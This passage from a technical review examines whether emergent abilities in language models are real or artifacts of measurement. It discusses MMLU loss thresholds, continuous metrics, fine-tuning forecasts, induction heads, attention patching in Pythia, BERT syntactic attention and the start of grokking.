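For a model that gives the same probabilities $q_1, \dots, q_4$ whatever the question, the average Brier score is

$$0.5 + q_1^2 + q_2^2 + q_3^2 + q_4^2,$$

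which is lowest, at 0.75, when all four probabilities are equal. An ignorant model can therefore improve its Brier score until it reaches 0.75, simply by learning not to favour any option. To do better, its probabilities have to depend on which answer is right. Du and colleagues found that no model did better than 0.75 before its loss reached the threshold.

The correct-choice probability is better evidence because unfounded confidence doesn't affect it. It is 0.25 in every row of the table. It also has no cutoff, so a small gain in knowledge on many questions would raise it a little even if the model's top choice never changed. But it stayed flat, which is a serious problem for the measurement explanation of MMLU.

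The example is also relevant to the earlier rescoring of Google's LaMDA, where Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo found that jumps disappeared under the Brier score. If the smaller LaMDA models' scores improved partly because the models became less confident in their guesses, the smooth improvement would not show that their ability was growing. Comparing each score with the score for assigning equal probability to every option would show whether this was the case.

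Two other groups also found that MMLU's bend remains under a continuous score. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, scored OpenLLaMA, an open reproduction of LLaMA, by the logarithm of its probabilities and saw the bend on both MMLU and CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 models from many families with a variant of the Brier score that uses only the correct option's share of the probability. Performance still rose sharply on MMLU and a BIG-Bench arithmetic test, but improved smoothly on a set of Persian questions. The scoring rule therefore seems to explain the jump on the Persian questions but not on the other two tests.

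The three studies also roughly agree on how much training compute a model needs to score above chance on MMLU. Wu and Lo put the threshold at about $3 \times 10^{22}$ arithmetic operations, and the earliest OpenLLaMA checkpoint above chance had used about $5 \times 10^{22}$. Du and colleagues' 28 smaller models all scored at chance level, and none of them can have used more than about $1.8 \times 10^{22}$.

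Du and colleagues did not report continuous scores for the mathematics problems. These problems require a model to write out its working, and only an exactly correct final answer counts, so the measurement explanation may still account for some of the flat stretch in the mathematics scores.

### A bend followed by a gradual climb

Du and colleagues report that performance "gradually climbs" once the loss falls below the critical value. The curve bends there but has no vertical jump. Retellings often exaggerate this result. Berti and colleagues, for example, write that performance "abruptly improved" below that value.

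Snell and colleagues describe this shape with a simple formula. If $L$ is a model's pre-training loss, its score is

$$\text{score} = A \cdot \max(E - L,\ 0) + B.$$

$B$ is the score for guessing, $E$ is the loss at which improvement begins, and $A$ is the slope after that. If $A$ were 50 percentage points per unit of loss, a model whose loss was 0.1 below $E$ would score 30% on MMLU, and one 0.2 below would score 35%. Models with similar losses would therefore have similar scores.

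A curve like this supports only half of the 2022 claim, because the rise is unpredictable from the flat part but not sharp.

Even the corner at $E$ may be an artifact of the formula, which Snell and colleagues chose because they wanted a definite point to forecast. They mention earlier work that described task performance well with an exponential function of the loss. An exponential curve has no threshold, but it rises so slowly at first that sampling error would hide the gain even on an exam as large as MMLU. The continuous metrics rule out substantial hidden progress during the flat stretch, but they can't show whether improvement starts at a particular point or is just too slow to detect before it.

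### Probability on the wrong options

A bend in the score curve that remains under continuous metrics could come from the calculation that turns a model's loss into an exam score, rather than from a new way of reasoning. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues investigated this possibility in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). Three of them also wrote the 2023 paper on GPT-3's arithmetic.

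The evaluator starts with the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, out of everything it could have written. The evaluator then converts this to a probability and divides it by the total probability of all the options to get the correct option's share. Accuracy depends only on whether that share is the largest.

Schaeffer and colleagues followed individual questions through these steps in five model families and 12 benchmarks, and measured how closely each score tracked training compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, the logarithm of the probability correlated with compute at above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. For the correct option's share, that fell to about 40%. Switching to the Brier score made little further difference, and switching to accuracy weakened the relationship again. Results on the other benchmarks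 were similar.

The correlation drops when the wrong options are included in the calculation. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.4. It answers correctly if it gives each of the three wrong options 0.2, but incorrectly if it puts the remaining 0.6 on one of them. Forecasting accuracy therefore also requires forecasting the probability of each wrong option on each question. Averaging over many questions doesn't solve this, because the average probability on wrong options is a poor predictor of whether one of them beats the correct option on a particular question.

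Schaeffer and colleagues also found that the probabilities of correct and incorrect options tend to rise together as compute increases. This helps explain how loss can improve on a task while the score stays flat, as Wei and colleagues saw in 2022. For example, a small model might give each of four options a probability of 0.001 because it gives little probability to any answer of that kind. A larger model that has learned what sort of answer should come next might give each option 0.2. The loss on the correct answer falls from 6.9 to 1.6, but that answer still has a quarter of the four options' total probability, so the exam score doesn't improve.

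This explains why a smooth loss is a poor guide to exam scores, but it doesn't explain the bend. Unpredictable shifts among wrong options should make scores noisy. It is hard to see why they would keep models of three sizes at 25% until their loss reached the same value. The flat stretch may even cause some of the weak correlation. While a model is guessing, the correct option's share is unrelated to the model's ability, so there is no reason to expect more compute to raise it. The largest model in Pythia, one of the five families, has 12 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. That took about $2 \times 10^{22}$ operations, which is below the level at which MMLU scores rose in the other studies.

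Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that continuous metrics such as the Brier score are not enough to make multiple-choice results predictable. This limits the usefulness of the remedy proposed in 2023.

### Easy and hard questions

A flat average can also hide opposing trends. Wu and Lo sorted MMLU's questions into ten groups by difficulty and plotted each group separately. On the easiest questions, scores rose with compute, then fell, then rose again. On the hardest, they fell and then rose. The two trends roughly offset each other in the smaller models, and the overall score began to climb at about the point where scores on the easy questions began their second rise. Five BIG-Bench tasks showed the same pattern to varying degrees.

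Wu and Lo suggest that performance on hard questions declines at first because these questions contain a distraction, an easier task that models learn to do first. One question asks in which direction heat *doesn't* flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. The correct option is "cold to hot without external energy". On average, the smaller models gave this a probability of only 0.18, and gave 0.29 to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be right if the question didn't contain "doesn't". A model that is learning physics but ignoring the negation would get worse at this question before it got better. But ignoring the negation doesn't explain why the models also gave 0.29 to "cold to hot ever".

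For the easy questions, Wu and Lo point to deep double descent, a pattern in which a network's error on new data falls, rises and then falls again as the network grows. They don't test whether this is the cause.

The definition of difficulty is a larger problem. A question counts as easy if the models below the threshold did well on it, and as hard if they did badly. Suppose that those models favor some options over others for reasons unrelated to which is correct. By chance, the favored option will be right on some questions, which will be labeled easy, and wrong on others, which will be labeled hard. If larger models favor the same options more strongly, the sorting would produce the opposing trends, with scores rising on the easy questions and falling on the hard ones while overall accuracy stays at 25%.

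One question in the easiest group suggests that this does happen. It asks roughly what percentage of Americans favoured the Social Security Act in 1935. The smaller models assigned a probability of 0.44 to option A (90%), 0.30 to B (70%), 0.17 to C (50%) and 0.09 to D (30%). The right answer was evidently A, but it seems unlikely that many small models had learned the polling history. A general preference for earlier letters or for larger numbers would produce the same probabilities.

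Sorting can't explain why both groups eventually improve or why the turn comes where it does. That turn is the bend, so the cancellation doesn't answer the main question.

Wu and Lo also used their curves to make forecasts. Using only models below the threshold, they fitted one polynomial to the easy questions and another to the hard ones, then averaged the two. On MMLU, this anticipated the rise, while a standard S-shaped curve fitted to accuracy did not. However, they located the threshold by hand on the full accuracy chart and chose the form of the polynomials to match trends they had already seen, which a forecaster with only the small models could not do.

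### Learning the answer format

A model might also fail an exam because it doesn't understand what kind of answer to give. To answer an MMLU question in the usual way, it has to connect each letter with the text beside it and respond with the letter of the option it thinks is true. A model that knew the chemistry but not this convention would score 25% under both accuracy and continuous metrics. Its score would rise once it learned the convention, even if it learned no more chemistry.

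Du and colleagues' results count against this as a full explanation. RACE, one of their reading tests, also consists of multiple-choice exam questions with solved examples in the prompt, yet scores on it improved from the start. Du and colleagues suggest that MMLU is harder. A RACE question comes with an article to answer it from, whereas MMLU requires the model to already know law, medicine or physics. The mathematics problems don't fit the explanation well either, since they have a similar threshold but no answer options.

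Snell and colleagues provide further evidence, although they didn't set out to study answer formats. If the format were the obstacle, showing the model solved questions should help. The bend on MMLU stayed in the same place whether the prompt contained five solved examples or none. They also tried prefix tuning, which trains a short sequence of numbers to place before the prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged. This improved the models that were already past the bend but did not move it.

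### Fine-tuning moves the bend

Changing the weights did move the point of emergence. Snell and colleagues fine-tuned OpenLLaMA checkpoints with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, training each further on examples from a particular task. The tasks were MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, which tests whether a model can judge if a sentence is grammatical. They then tested the tuned models on held-out questions from the same task.

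Fine-tuning kept the shape of the curves but moved the bend to a higher pre-training loss. Some checkpoints that scored at chance when prompted scored above chance after fine-tuning, and more fine-tuning data moved the bend further. At any given pre-training loss, the effect was the same for all three model sizes.

On MMLU, a very small change to the weights moved the bend about as far as adjusting every weight freely. The researchers used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and adds a correction to them. The result came from the simplest version, rank 1, which builds the correction to each table of weights from just two lists of numbers.

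These results suggest that some models below the threshold have a latent ability, which they don't display when prompted. The case is strongest for MMLU. Fine-tuning on some exam questions can't teach a model many of the facts that other questions test, so a model that beats chance after fine-tuning probably knew some of them already. A rank-1 correction is enough, which also suggests that the ability was latent. The evidence is weaker for GSM8K because the training problems can teach methods that also work on new problems.

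Snell and colleagues leave open whether fine-tuning reveals existing abilities or speeds up a change inside the network that more pre-training would have caused anyway. Two of their findings make it unlikely that all the abilities already existed. The amount of fine-tuning data matters, as one would expect if the model is learning from it. And even after fine-tuning, the weakest checkpoints were no better than chance on MMLU and GSM8K, so they lacked something that this amount of fine-tuning could not supply.

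Under the mechanism explanation, then, a new computation may form before the prompted score bends. If a model already has the relevant circuit but doesn't use it in response to an ordinary prompt, researchers who compare models on either side of the bend will miss the point at which the circuit formed. A flat score shows only that prompting failed to bring the ability out, which also weakens the case for calling the ability "absent," as the 2022 definition does.

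Fine-tuning also gives a way to forecast the bend. Snell and colleagues fitted the formula

$$E(D) = k\,(\log D)^{\alpha} + C$$

to the position of the bend after fine-tuning on $D$ examples, and then extended it down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. They fitted it only to the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints, which had near-trivial scores on all four tasks, and checked the results against the larger models. All four forecasts fell within 0.1 of the true loss. By Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law, a difference of that size at a loss of 2 is worth about a doubling of the number of parameters.

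This comes closer to what Wei asked for in 2023 than the rescoring of GPT-3 did, because the forecast starts from models on the flat part of the curve. However, the method worked for MMLU only up to 4.3 times the compute of the most heavily trained model used in the fit, and for CommonsenseQA only up to 1.9 times. Its error also grew when the researchers fine-tuned on one random sample of each size instead of their usual two, rising from 0.04 to 0.24 on MMLU and from 0.003 to 1.56 on CommonsenseQA.

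Meta's LLaMA 2 models, with up to 70 billion parameters, solved at most 0.16% of a set of difficult programming problems. Snell and colleagues also used fine-tuned versions to estimate that a model of the same family would begin to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, though nobody could check this prediction.

### The loss threshold on other training data

Du and colleagues claim that loss predicts performance when the training text, tokenizer and architecture stay the same. They warn that the losses of models trained on different text are not directly comparable, so the 2.2 threshold is not a universal constant. They did a limited check on other models by reading losses and scores off the charts in Meta's LLaMA paper. Most points followed a common trend, but the charts cover question-answering and commonsense tasks and none of the four datasets with a threshold.

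OpenLLaMA offers a more direct test, because its first and second versions differ only in their training text. Snell and colleagues compared the two by their loss on C4, a collection of web text. On MMLU and CommonsenseQA, the second version began to improve at a higher C4 loss than the first. So two models can predict web text equally well while only one of them scores above chance on an exam.

Berti and colleagues report later studies with similar findings. In one from 2025, Elhady and colleagues described two models with matching perplexity, and so the same average loss, that differed greatly on emergent tasks after a change in the kind of training text. Average loss may be a good summary of how much a model has learned from one mixture of text, but it doesn't show which skills the model has learned.

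Berti and colleagues also report that Sun and Wang (2025) analysed scores from thousands of models on a public leaderboard and found no sharp transition on any of 12 benchmarks, including MMLU. The curves were continuous, often wavy, and levelled off at different sizes. This is good evidence that a sharp rise at one model size is not typical of models in general. It is a weak test of the loss threshold, because models with the same number of parameters can have very different losses, and pooling them would blur a bend even if every model family had one.

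A 2025 study by Gu and colleagues, as described by Berti and colleagues, suggests why the mixture of training data matters so much. Gu and colleagues trained models on web text combined with a small set of invented biographies. Below a critical proportion of biographies, a model memorised almost none of them, even after training on each fact thousands of times. Above it, the model began to learn them. A similar transition occurred as models grew, and both were visible in the loss on the biographies, which is a continuous measure. Gu and colleagues explain this by limited capacity. A small model lowers its overall loss most by using its parameters for common patterns in the web text. It starts to store rarer facts only when it has spare capacity, or when they become common enough that storing them lowers the loss more than using the same parameters for other patterns.

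Something similar could happen with MMLU, where many questions depend on specialised facts that are rare in ordinary text. Scores would stay at chance until models had the capacity to store such facts, and would climb gradually as they stored more. The change would be real, and no scoring rule would remove it, but it would come from memorised facts rather than a general algorithm. This explanation would also fit the difference between the two versions of OpenLLaMA if the second version's training text contained more of the relevant facts. It is less plausible for GSM8K, where the problems require little specialised knowledge but several steps of arithmetic in the right order.

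## Copying from context: attention patterns that appear abruptly

Copying from earlier text is a better test of the mechanism explanation than exam questions, because researchers have worked out how small transformers do it. After processing "Mrs Dursley", a model can use that earlier text to predict "Dursley" the next time "Mrs" appears.

### How two attention heads copy a sequence

At each position $i$ in the text, an attention head computes three lists of numbers: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. It compares the query at the current position with the key at every position up to that point, and turns the results into weights that add up to 1. Leaving out a scaling constant, the weights and the head's output are

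$$w_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j)}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m)}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} w_{ij}\, v_j.$$

The weights are the head's attention pattern. Keys and queries determine which positions the head reads from, and values determine what it takes from them.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe how two heads in different layers continue the sequence A B … A with B:

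1. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each token to the one before it and copies that token's identity forward. The position of B now also contains the information that A came before it.
2. In the later layer, an induction head makes its query from the current token, A, and its keys from what the first head wrote. The key at B's position matches, so most of the attention goes there.
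3. The value at that position carries the identity of B. The induction head passes this on to the output, which raises the probability of B.

An ordinary one-layer transformer can't do this, because the keys in its only layer contain no information about the preceding token. With two layers, the rule works for any A and B, even random tokens that never occurred together in the training data, so it is a general algorithm for repeating sequences. It is closer to a heuristic for predicting ordinary text, because A is often followed by something new.

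### The transition in 34 models

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training, from one-layer models to a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters. To see how much a model gained from context, they compared its average loss on the 50th token of a passage with its average loss on the 500th. Early in training, the later token's loss was lower by less than 0.15, which corresponds to about 16% more probability on the correct token. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, the difference rose to about 0.4, or 49% more probability. It then stayed near that level, and was much the same in every model with more than one layer. (Elsewhere in the paper, they put the transition in the small models at 1 to 3 billion tokens.)

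Induction heads formed in the same window, and the training loss showed a bump, a stretch where it fell more steeply than before or after. A single skill such as addition barely affects the average loss, so a visible bump means that many predictions changed at once. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models got better at completing "Dursleys" after its first appearance, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because every earlier "Mrs" in the passage was followed by "Dursley". The one-layer models formed no induction heads, gained little from context and showed no bump.

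The measurement explanation does not easily account for this result. The score is a difference between two losses, with no cutoff and no requirement to get several tokens right. Olsson and colleagues also saved the small models often, about every 50 million tokens. The evidence for a sudden change is weaker in the large models, which have only 14 or 15 checkpoints each. The number of training steps doubles from one checkpoint to the next, so a single gap can cover most of the window in which the change occurs.

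The transition may also be less abrupt in some models. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) compares induction heads with attention sinks, heads that put most of their attention on the first token regardless of the text. In models with about a billion parameters, one kind of head formed 10 to 20 times later in training than the other. One kind also formed gradually and the other suddenly, and the gradual kind was apparently the induction heads.

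### Making induction heads easier to form, and removing them

Induction heads and the ability that appears with them may have a common cause. Olsson and colleagues suggest that the models might have been learning at this point to combine layers in general, which would enable induction heads and other useful computations at the same time. Barez and colleagues point out that timing alone can't establish that the circuit produced the ability.

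Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture. In their "smeared key" models, each head can mix the key at one position with the key at the position before:

$$k_j' = \sigma(\alpha)\, k_j + \bigl(1 - \sigma(\alpha)\bigr)\, k_{j-1}.$$

Training sets $\alpha$ separately for each head, and $\sigma(\alpha)$ lies between 0 and 1. The key at B's position can include A's key, so a single layer is enough for an induction head. With this change, a one-layer model went through the transition, and a two-layer model went through it earlier than an ordinary model of the same size. Smearing could also help with other computations that depend on pairs of neighbouring tokens, but this result is hard to explain unless induction heads, or something very like them, play a large role.

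Olsson and colleagues also removed individual heads from trained models, in more than 50,000 tests. In small models without feed-forward layers, almost all the benefit of context came from induction heads. In small models with feed-forward layers, removing the heads also reduced the benefit, but their contribution was harder to determine because the feed-forward layers process the heads' output. They did not run these tests on the full-sized models. They rate the evidence that induction heads provide most in-context learning as strong and causal for small models without feed-forward layers, but medium and correlational for large models.

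The training data also affects how induction heads form. In an experiment in *Patterning* (2026), suppressing certain training tokens almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming, while giving those tokens more weight made the heads form sooner. Models trained with normal weighting usually had one induction head, and those with the highest weighting often had three.

### Parts that slow each other down

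In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) investigated why the change is sudden. They trained two-layer, attention-only transformers on short sequences containing two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the two characters again. The model had to give the repeated character's label. The labels changed at random from one sequence to the next, so the model could not solve the task by memorising them.

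With five possible labels, random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The network soon reached 50% accuracy by choosing between the two labels it had just seen. It stayed there for a while, then jumped to 99.99%. It also succeeded with characters and pairs of labels not in the training data, which suggests that it had learned a general method for this task.

To find out what the network was learning during the plateau, Singh and colleagues used a technique they call clamping, in which they fixed some of the network's internal quantities at ideal values from the start of training and let it learn the rest. Supplying a perfect previous-token attention pattern did not remove the plateau or the sudden drop in loss. The loss fell smoothly when the network only had to learn to copy a label to the output, and fairly smoothly when it only had to learn to match the query to the right key. When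 the network had to learn this matching and the first-layer head together, the plateau and sudden drop returned.

They conclude that three sub-circuits interact: a first-layer head that passes on the previous token's identity, the matching step in the induction head, and the copying step. A toy model shows how parts that improve smoothly on their own can produce a jump together. Singh and colleagues used three vectors, but three numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$, are enough to show the effect. Suppose the network needs their product to be 1 and its loss is

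$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - abc)^2.$$

Gradient descent, the usual method of training, increases $a$ at a rate proportional to $(1 - abc)\,bc$. If all three numbers start at 0.1, this rate is about 0.01. Clamping $b$ and $c$ at 1 raises the rate to 0.9, so $a$ grows 90 times faster. Without clamping, each number grows very slowly until the others have grown. When all three reach 0.5, the rate is about 0.22, or 22 times what it was at the start.

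Multiplication also made the rise in GPT-3's arithmetic scores look sudden, but there it happened in the scoring rule. Here it happens inside the network and slows the learning itself, so no change of metric would remove the plateau. This supports the mechanism explanation, although no single part of the mechanism has to appear suddenly. Singh and colleagues could delay the jump either by using more kinds of character, which made matching take longer to learn, or by using more labels, which made copying take longer.

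Their results also show a problem with removing heads one at a time. The strongest of the eight heads in the second layer scored about 98% by itself, and the other seven scored about 98% without it. Removing one head therefore made almost no difference, even though the heads were essential as a group. Olsson and colleagues had warned that their own tests could underestimate individual heads for this reason.

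### Grammar in BERT

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, studied another abrupt change in attention. They trained BERT, a model that learns to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. In a trained BERT, some heads specialise in grammatical relations. In "the bird builds ugly nests", one head might attend from "nests" to its adjective, "ugly", and another from "nests" to the verb, "builds".

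Chen and colleagues measured how often the attention patterns picked out the right grammatical neighbour. In all three training runs, this score spiked within a brief window, while the loss was falling steeply. Afterwards, the model began to improve on BLiMP, which tests whether it gives a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in each pair. The jumps remained when measured with continuous metrics.

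They then added a term to the training loss that either rewarded or penalised attention to grammatical neighbours. The table gives their results after 100,000 training steps, each averaged over three runs.

| Training | Loss on hidden words | Score on BLiMP |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 74% |
| Syntactic attention rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Syntactic attention penalised throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
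| Syntactic attention penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

Penalising syntactic attention throughout training prevented the sudden improvement in grammar. Chen and colleagues conclude that this structure is necessary for the model's grammatical abilities, but that is too strong as a general claim. Guessing would score 50%, so a model that scores 67% still has a good deal of grammatical knowledge, and they acknowledge that the network eventually finds other ways to represent some of it. The penalty may also do damage unrelated to grammar, because the words grammatically related to a word are often the most useful for predicting it. Among the ordinary runs, those with more syntactic attention did not have better language abilities.

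When Chen and colleagues (last row of the table) penalised syntactic attention, the loss dropped early, after about 6,000 steps, which suggests that the model was learning some other strategy. When they lifted the penalty before that point, syntactic attention also formed, sooner and more strongly than usual. The resulting model was slightly better than an ordinary one, though the advantage was no longer significant after longer training. If they kept the penalty on for much longer, syntactic attention never spiked. Lifting the penalty in the middle of the early drop produced the worst models.

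Chen and colleagues see this as competition between strategies, with syntactic attention as a simpler strategy that can crowd out more useful patterns. If they are right, a structure that forms abruptly, makes sense to humans and affects performance may still be a fairly crude heuristic.

### Patching attention patterns in Pythia

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Vatsal Baherwani and colleagues at New York University tested ordinary text-predicting models just before and just after they gained an ability, which neither of the experiments above did. They used Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, with ten training runs at each size that differed only in their random seed.

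Their main tool was patching. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) explains the usual method with two prompts, one about which city the Eiffel Tower is in and one about which city the Colosseum is in. The researcher runs the model on the first prompt and records the activity of one component, such as an attention head. They then run the model on the second prompt but overwrite that component's activity with the recording. If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, the component helps determine the answer.

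Baherwani and colleagues kept the prompt the same but changed the model. They found the first checkpoint at which the model's top choice for the next token was correct, and copied attention patterns from it into the checkpoint before, which still gave the wrong answer. They replaced only the weights $w_{ij}$ and left the values $v_j$ unchanged. If the earlier checkpoint then gives the correct answer, it already had most of what it needed and was only attending to the wrong positions.

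They did this for four tasks:

- repeating a string of tokens up to its last token
- completing a word that had appeared earlier, such as adding "tion" to "atten"
- continuing a numbered list
- finding the recipient in a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is Mary.

On each task, the probability of the correct token stayed very small and then jumped from one checkpoint to the next. To find which heads mattered, Baherwani and colleagues patched them one at a time. They then patched the 16 heads with the largest effects simultaneously, which recovered most of the difference between the two checkpoints. For the string-repetition task, the important heads included one that attended to the previous token and one that attended to the token to copy, as an induction circuit requires. In the sentence about Mary and John, one head shifted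 its attention from John to Mary.

Larger models learned to repeat the string earlier on average, and more reliably. Some of the smaller models never learned it, depending on the seed, but all ten runs succeeded at both 160 and 410 million parameters. This suggests how a jump during training could produce a jump across model sizes. If training stops at a fixed point, most large models may have made the jump by then and most small ones may not have, even though a small model could learn the same pattern with more training or a different seed.

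The jump could come from the choice of metric. Baherwani and colleagues argue that it can't come from a harsh metric, since the probability of the correct token is continuous, but a rise in that probability from 0.0001 to 0.01 is invisible on a chart that runs from 0 to 1, even though it halves the loss, from 9.2 to 4.6. Steady progress in the loss can therefore look like a long flat stretch followed by a jump in probability. After the first 1,000 steps, the checkpoints are also 1,000 steps apart, which is about 2 billion tokens of training. The whole transition that Olsson and colleagues described took about 2.5 billion, so a change that looks instantaneous here could have been gradual between checkpoints.

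The patching results don't depend on either point. They are good evidence that the model lacked only the necessary attention patterns just before its answer changed. They can't show how the rest of the circuit formed, because the earlier checkpoint already contained it.

The tests are also narrow. Each one measured a single example, and Baherwani and colleagues chose the 16 heads by their effect on that example, so the results don't show that these heads would be enough for others. The largest model has less than half a billion parameters, and the tasks are elementary. The researchers acknowledge that it is an open question whether the same explanation holds for arithmetic or exam questions in much larger models.

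### One row at a time

Baherwani and colleagues studied attention patterns by training small transformers on an artificial task for which they knew the correct patterns. The model receives 16 random bits (zeros and ones) and must predict 16 more. Each output bit depends on three of the input bits. It is 1 if an odd number of those three are 1, and 0 otherwise. For example, if an output depends on inputs 2, 7 and 11, and their values are 1, 0 and 1, the output is 0.

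Written as a formula, the task is

$$y = Ax \bmod 2,$$

where $x$ is the list of input bits, $y$ is the list of output bits, and $A$ is a grid of zeros and ones with 16 rows. Each row has three ones, which mark the inputs for one output. The grid stays the same throughout a training run, so the model has to discover 16 sets of three inputs.

The loss stayed flat for long stretches and then dropped sharply, several times over. By tracking each output bit separately, Baherwani and colleagues found that each drop occurred when the model learned one row of the grid. A model that guesses an output bit has a loss of 0.69 on it. Once the model has learned the row, that loss falls to nearly 0, which takes about 0.04 off the average over the 16 outputs. In one case, two attention heads had spread their attention almost evenly at step 2,500. By step 3,000, they were attending to the right inputs for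 one row. Different seeds learned the rows in different orders and at different times. (Many small drops of this kind can add up to a smooth curve when a model has far more to learn.)

The arithmetic of the task helps explain the sudden drops. A model that uses only two of the three inputs for an output can't do better than guessing, because the third is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Partial learning therefore improves neither accuracy nor loss. It does help in many real tasks, so the drops may be sharper here than in those.

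When Baherwani and colleagues adjusted the attention scores to favour the correct inputs, the model learned the task smoothly and almost at once. In a harder version, where each output depended on eight inputs, ordinary training made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, while the adjusted model learned the task in under 1,000. The hard part was learning which inputs to attend to, since the calculation itself was easy to learn.

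Longer inputs made the search harder. With 32 bits instead of 16, the model almost never learned the task within 10,000 steps, except when each output depended on a single input or on all of them. Adding attention heads helped, possibly because each head searches for the right pattern separately, but adding layers made learning harder. On a second task, where the model had to infer a rule from earlier steps before applying it, adding layers helped. Whether extra parameters speed up learning therefore depends on the task and on where they are added.

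Each drop on the 16-bit task reflects a real change inside the network, but the model doesn't learn a general method at any of them. Knowing one row gives no information about the others, so the model solves the whole task by learning 16 separate pieces of information. The patterns it learns are also tied to fixed positions, whereas an induction head has to use the content of the text to find its target. Baherwani and colleagues warn that content-dependent patterns may behave differently.

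### How general copying is

Baherwani and colleagues report that Pythia models became able to solve different examples of the string-repetition task at different points in training. If a model had a single general procedure for copying, it should become able to copy all strings at about the same time. In the 410-million-parameter models, two examples shared on average about 6 of their 16 most important heads, compared with between one and two if heads were chosen at random. In one of the seven runs they compared, the examples shared only about two. The researchers suggest that the model may learn the copying procedure all at once but learn separately when to apply it. The partial overlap would also fit several copying circuits that share some components.

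Some induction heads do more than copy exact sequences. In their 13-billion-parameter model, Olsson and colleagues found one that also attended to the matching word in a translation. Another worked on invented lists where each line paired two words, such as a month and an animal or a colour and a fruit, and numbered the pair by type. It put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same type. These few examples were hand-picked, but they show that heads can match by meaning as well as by identical tokens.

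Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, studied a statistical version of copying. They trained transformers on sequences in which each token depends only on the one before it, according to probabilities that change from one sequence to the next. The best strategy is to count which tokens have followed the current one so far. If A has been followed by B three times and by C once, for example, B is the better guess after A. The models first gave every token the same probability, then used each token's overall frequency in the sequence, and finally switched quickly to the best strategy. Edelman and colleagues found evidence that relying on overall frequency may delay this switch.

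Many prompts require more than copying. If a prompt gives the capitals of France and Japan and then asks for Italy's, the word "Rome" does not appear in the text. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Induction Heads*, built a small problem of this kind. They invented three tasks, each with its own set of labels for the same items. A two-layer transformer saw four items with their labels under one task and had to give a new item's label under that task.

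With one attention head per layer, the model went through three stages. It first ignored the examples and gave a label it had memorised for the item, which was right 30% to 40% of the time. It then used the labels in the examples without connecting them to their items, and accuracy reached about 75%. In the last stage, the first layer joined each item to its label, the second layer used these pairs to identify the task, and accuracy rose to 100%.

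The middle stage is a good example of a heuristic. Suppose there are only two tasks, and the new item has label 5 under one and label 9 under the other. If no two items share a label within a task, and label 5 appears in the examples, it must belong to another item, so the answer is 9. If neither label appears, the model has to guess. With $K$ items and four examples, the formula that Minegishi and colleagues derived for this strategy simplifies to

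$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{2}{K-1},$$

which gives 79% for 8 items and 56% for 32. Their models' accuracy matched the formula closely when they allowed only the attention patterns for this stage.

The final circuit is more general, but it chooses among tasks the model has already memorised, and the experiment does not show that it could learn a new one from examples. Minegishi and colleagues also looked for similar attention patterns in GPT2-XL, an older 48-layer language model, using prompts with two labelled film reviews. Attention from labels to their reviews was strongest in the early layers, and attention to the labels was strongest in later ones, as they expected. They did not test whether the model's answers depended on these patterns.

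Other work also suggests that models use more than induction heads to learn from examples in a prompt. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports that function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task, emerge later in training than induction heads.

When Minegishi and colleagues gave their model two attention heads per layer instead of one, the steps in the accuracy curve largely disappeared, but the attention patterns still changed abruptly. The second head passed through the elimination strategy on its way to the full method, while the first kept using the labels memorised for each item. The model with two heads could therefore keep its old strategy while learning the general one, whereas the model with one head had to replace it. This shows that a new mechanism can form abruptly even when accuracy improves smoothly.

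## Modular addition: an algorithm that forms before accuracy jumps

In the copying experiments, the circuit and the ability appeared at about the same time, as far as anyone could tell from the spacing of the checkpoints. Researchers have managed to separate the two in modular addition. Modular addition works like a clock, where five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. In general, $a + b \bmod P$ is the remainder after dividing $a + b$ by the modulus $P$. Researchers have worked out nearly the whole procedure that a small transformer learns for this task, so they can measure how much of it already existed at each checkpoint.

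### Grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained two-layer transformers with about 400,000 parameters to fill in tables of results for operations such as addition and division modulo 97. Each number was a separate symbol, with nothing to show that 12 comes after 11, so the network had to learn how the numbers relate from the equations alone. Power and colleagues trained the network on a random share of each table and tested it on the rest.

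In their best-known run, the network trained on half of the division table. It got almost all the training equations right in under 1,000 steps. On the other half, it barely improved until about 100,000 steps, and it took nearly a million to get almost everything right. They named this pattern grokking, after a word from a Robert Heinlein novel.

A harsh metric can't explain the jump, because each answer is a single token and the test half of the table contains more than 4,000 equations. A continuous score would have been misleading, since the loss on the test equations rose between about 100 and 100,000 steps before it fell. The network was probably becoming more confident in its wrong answers.

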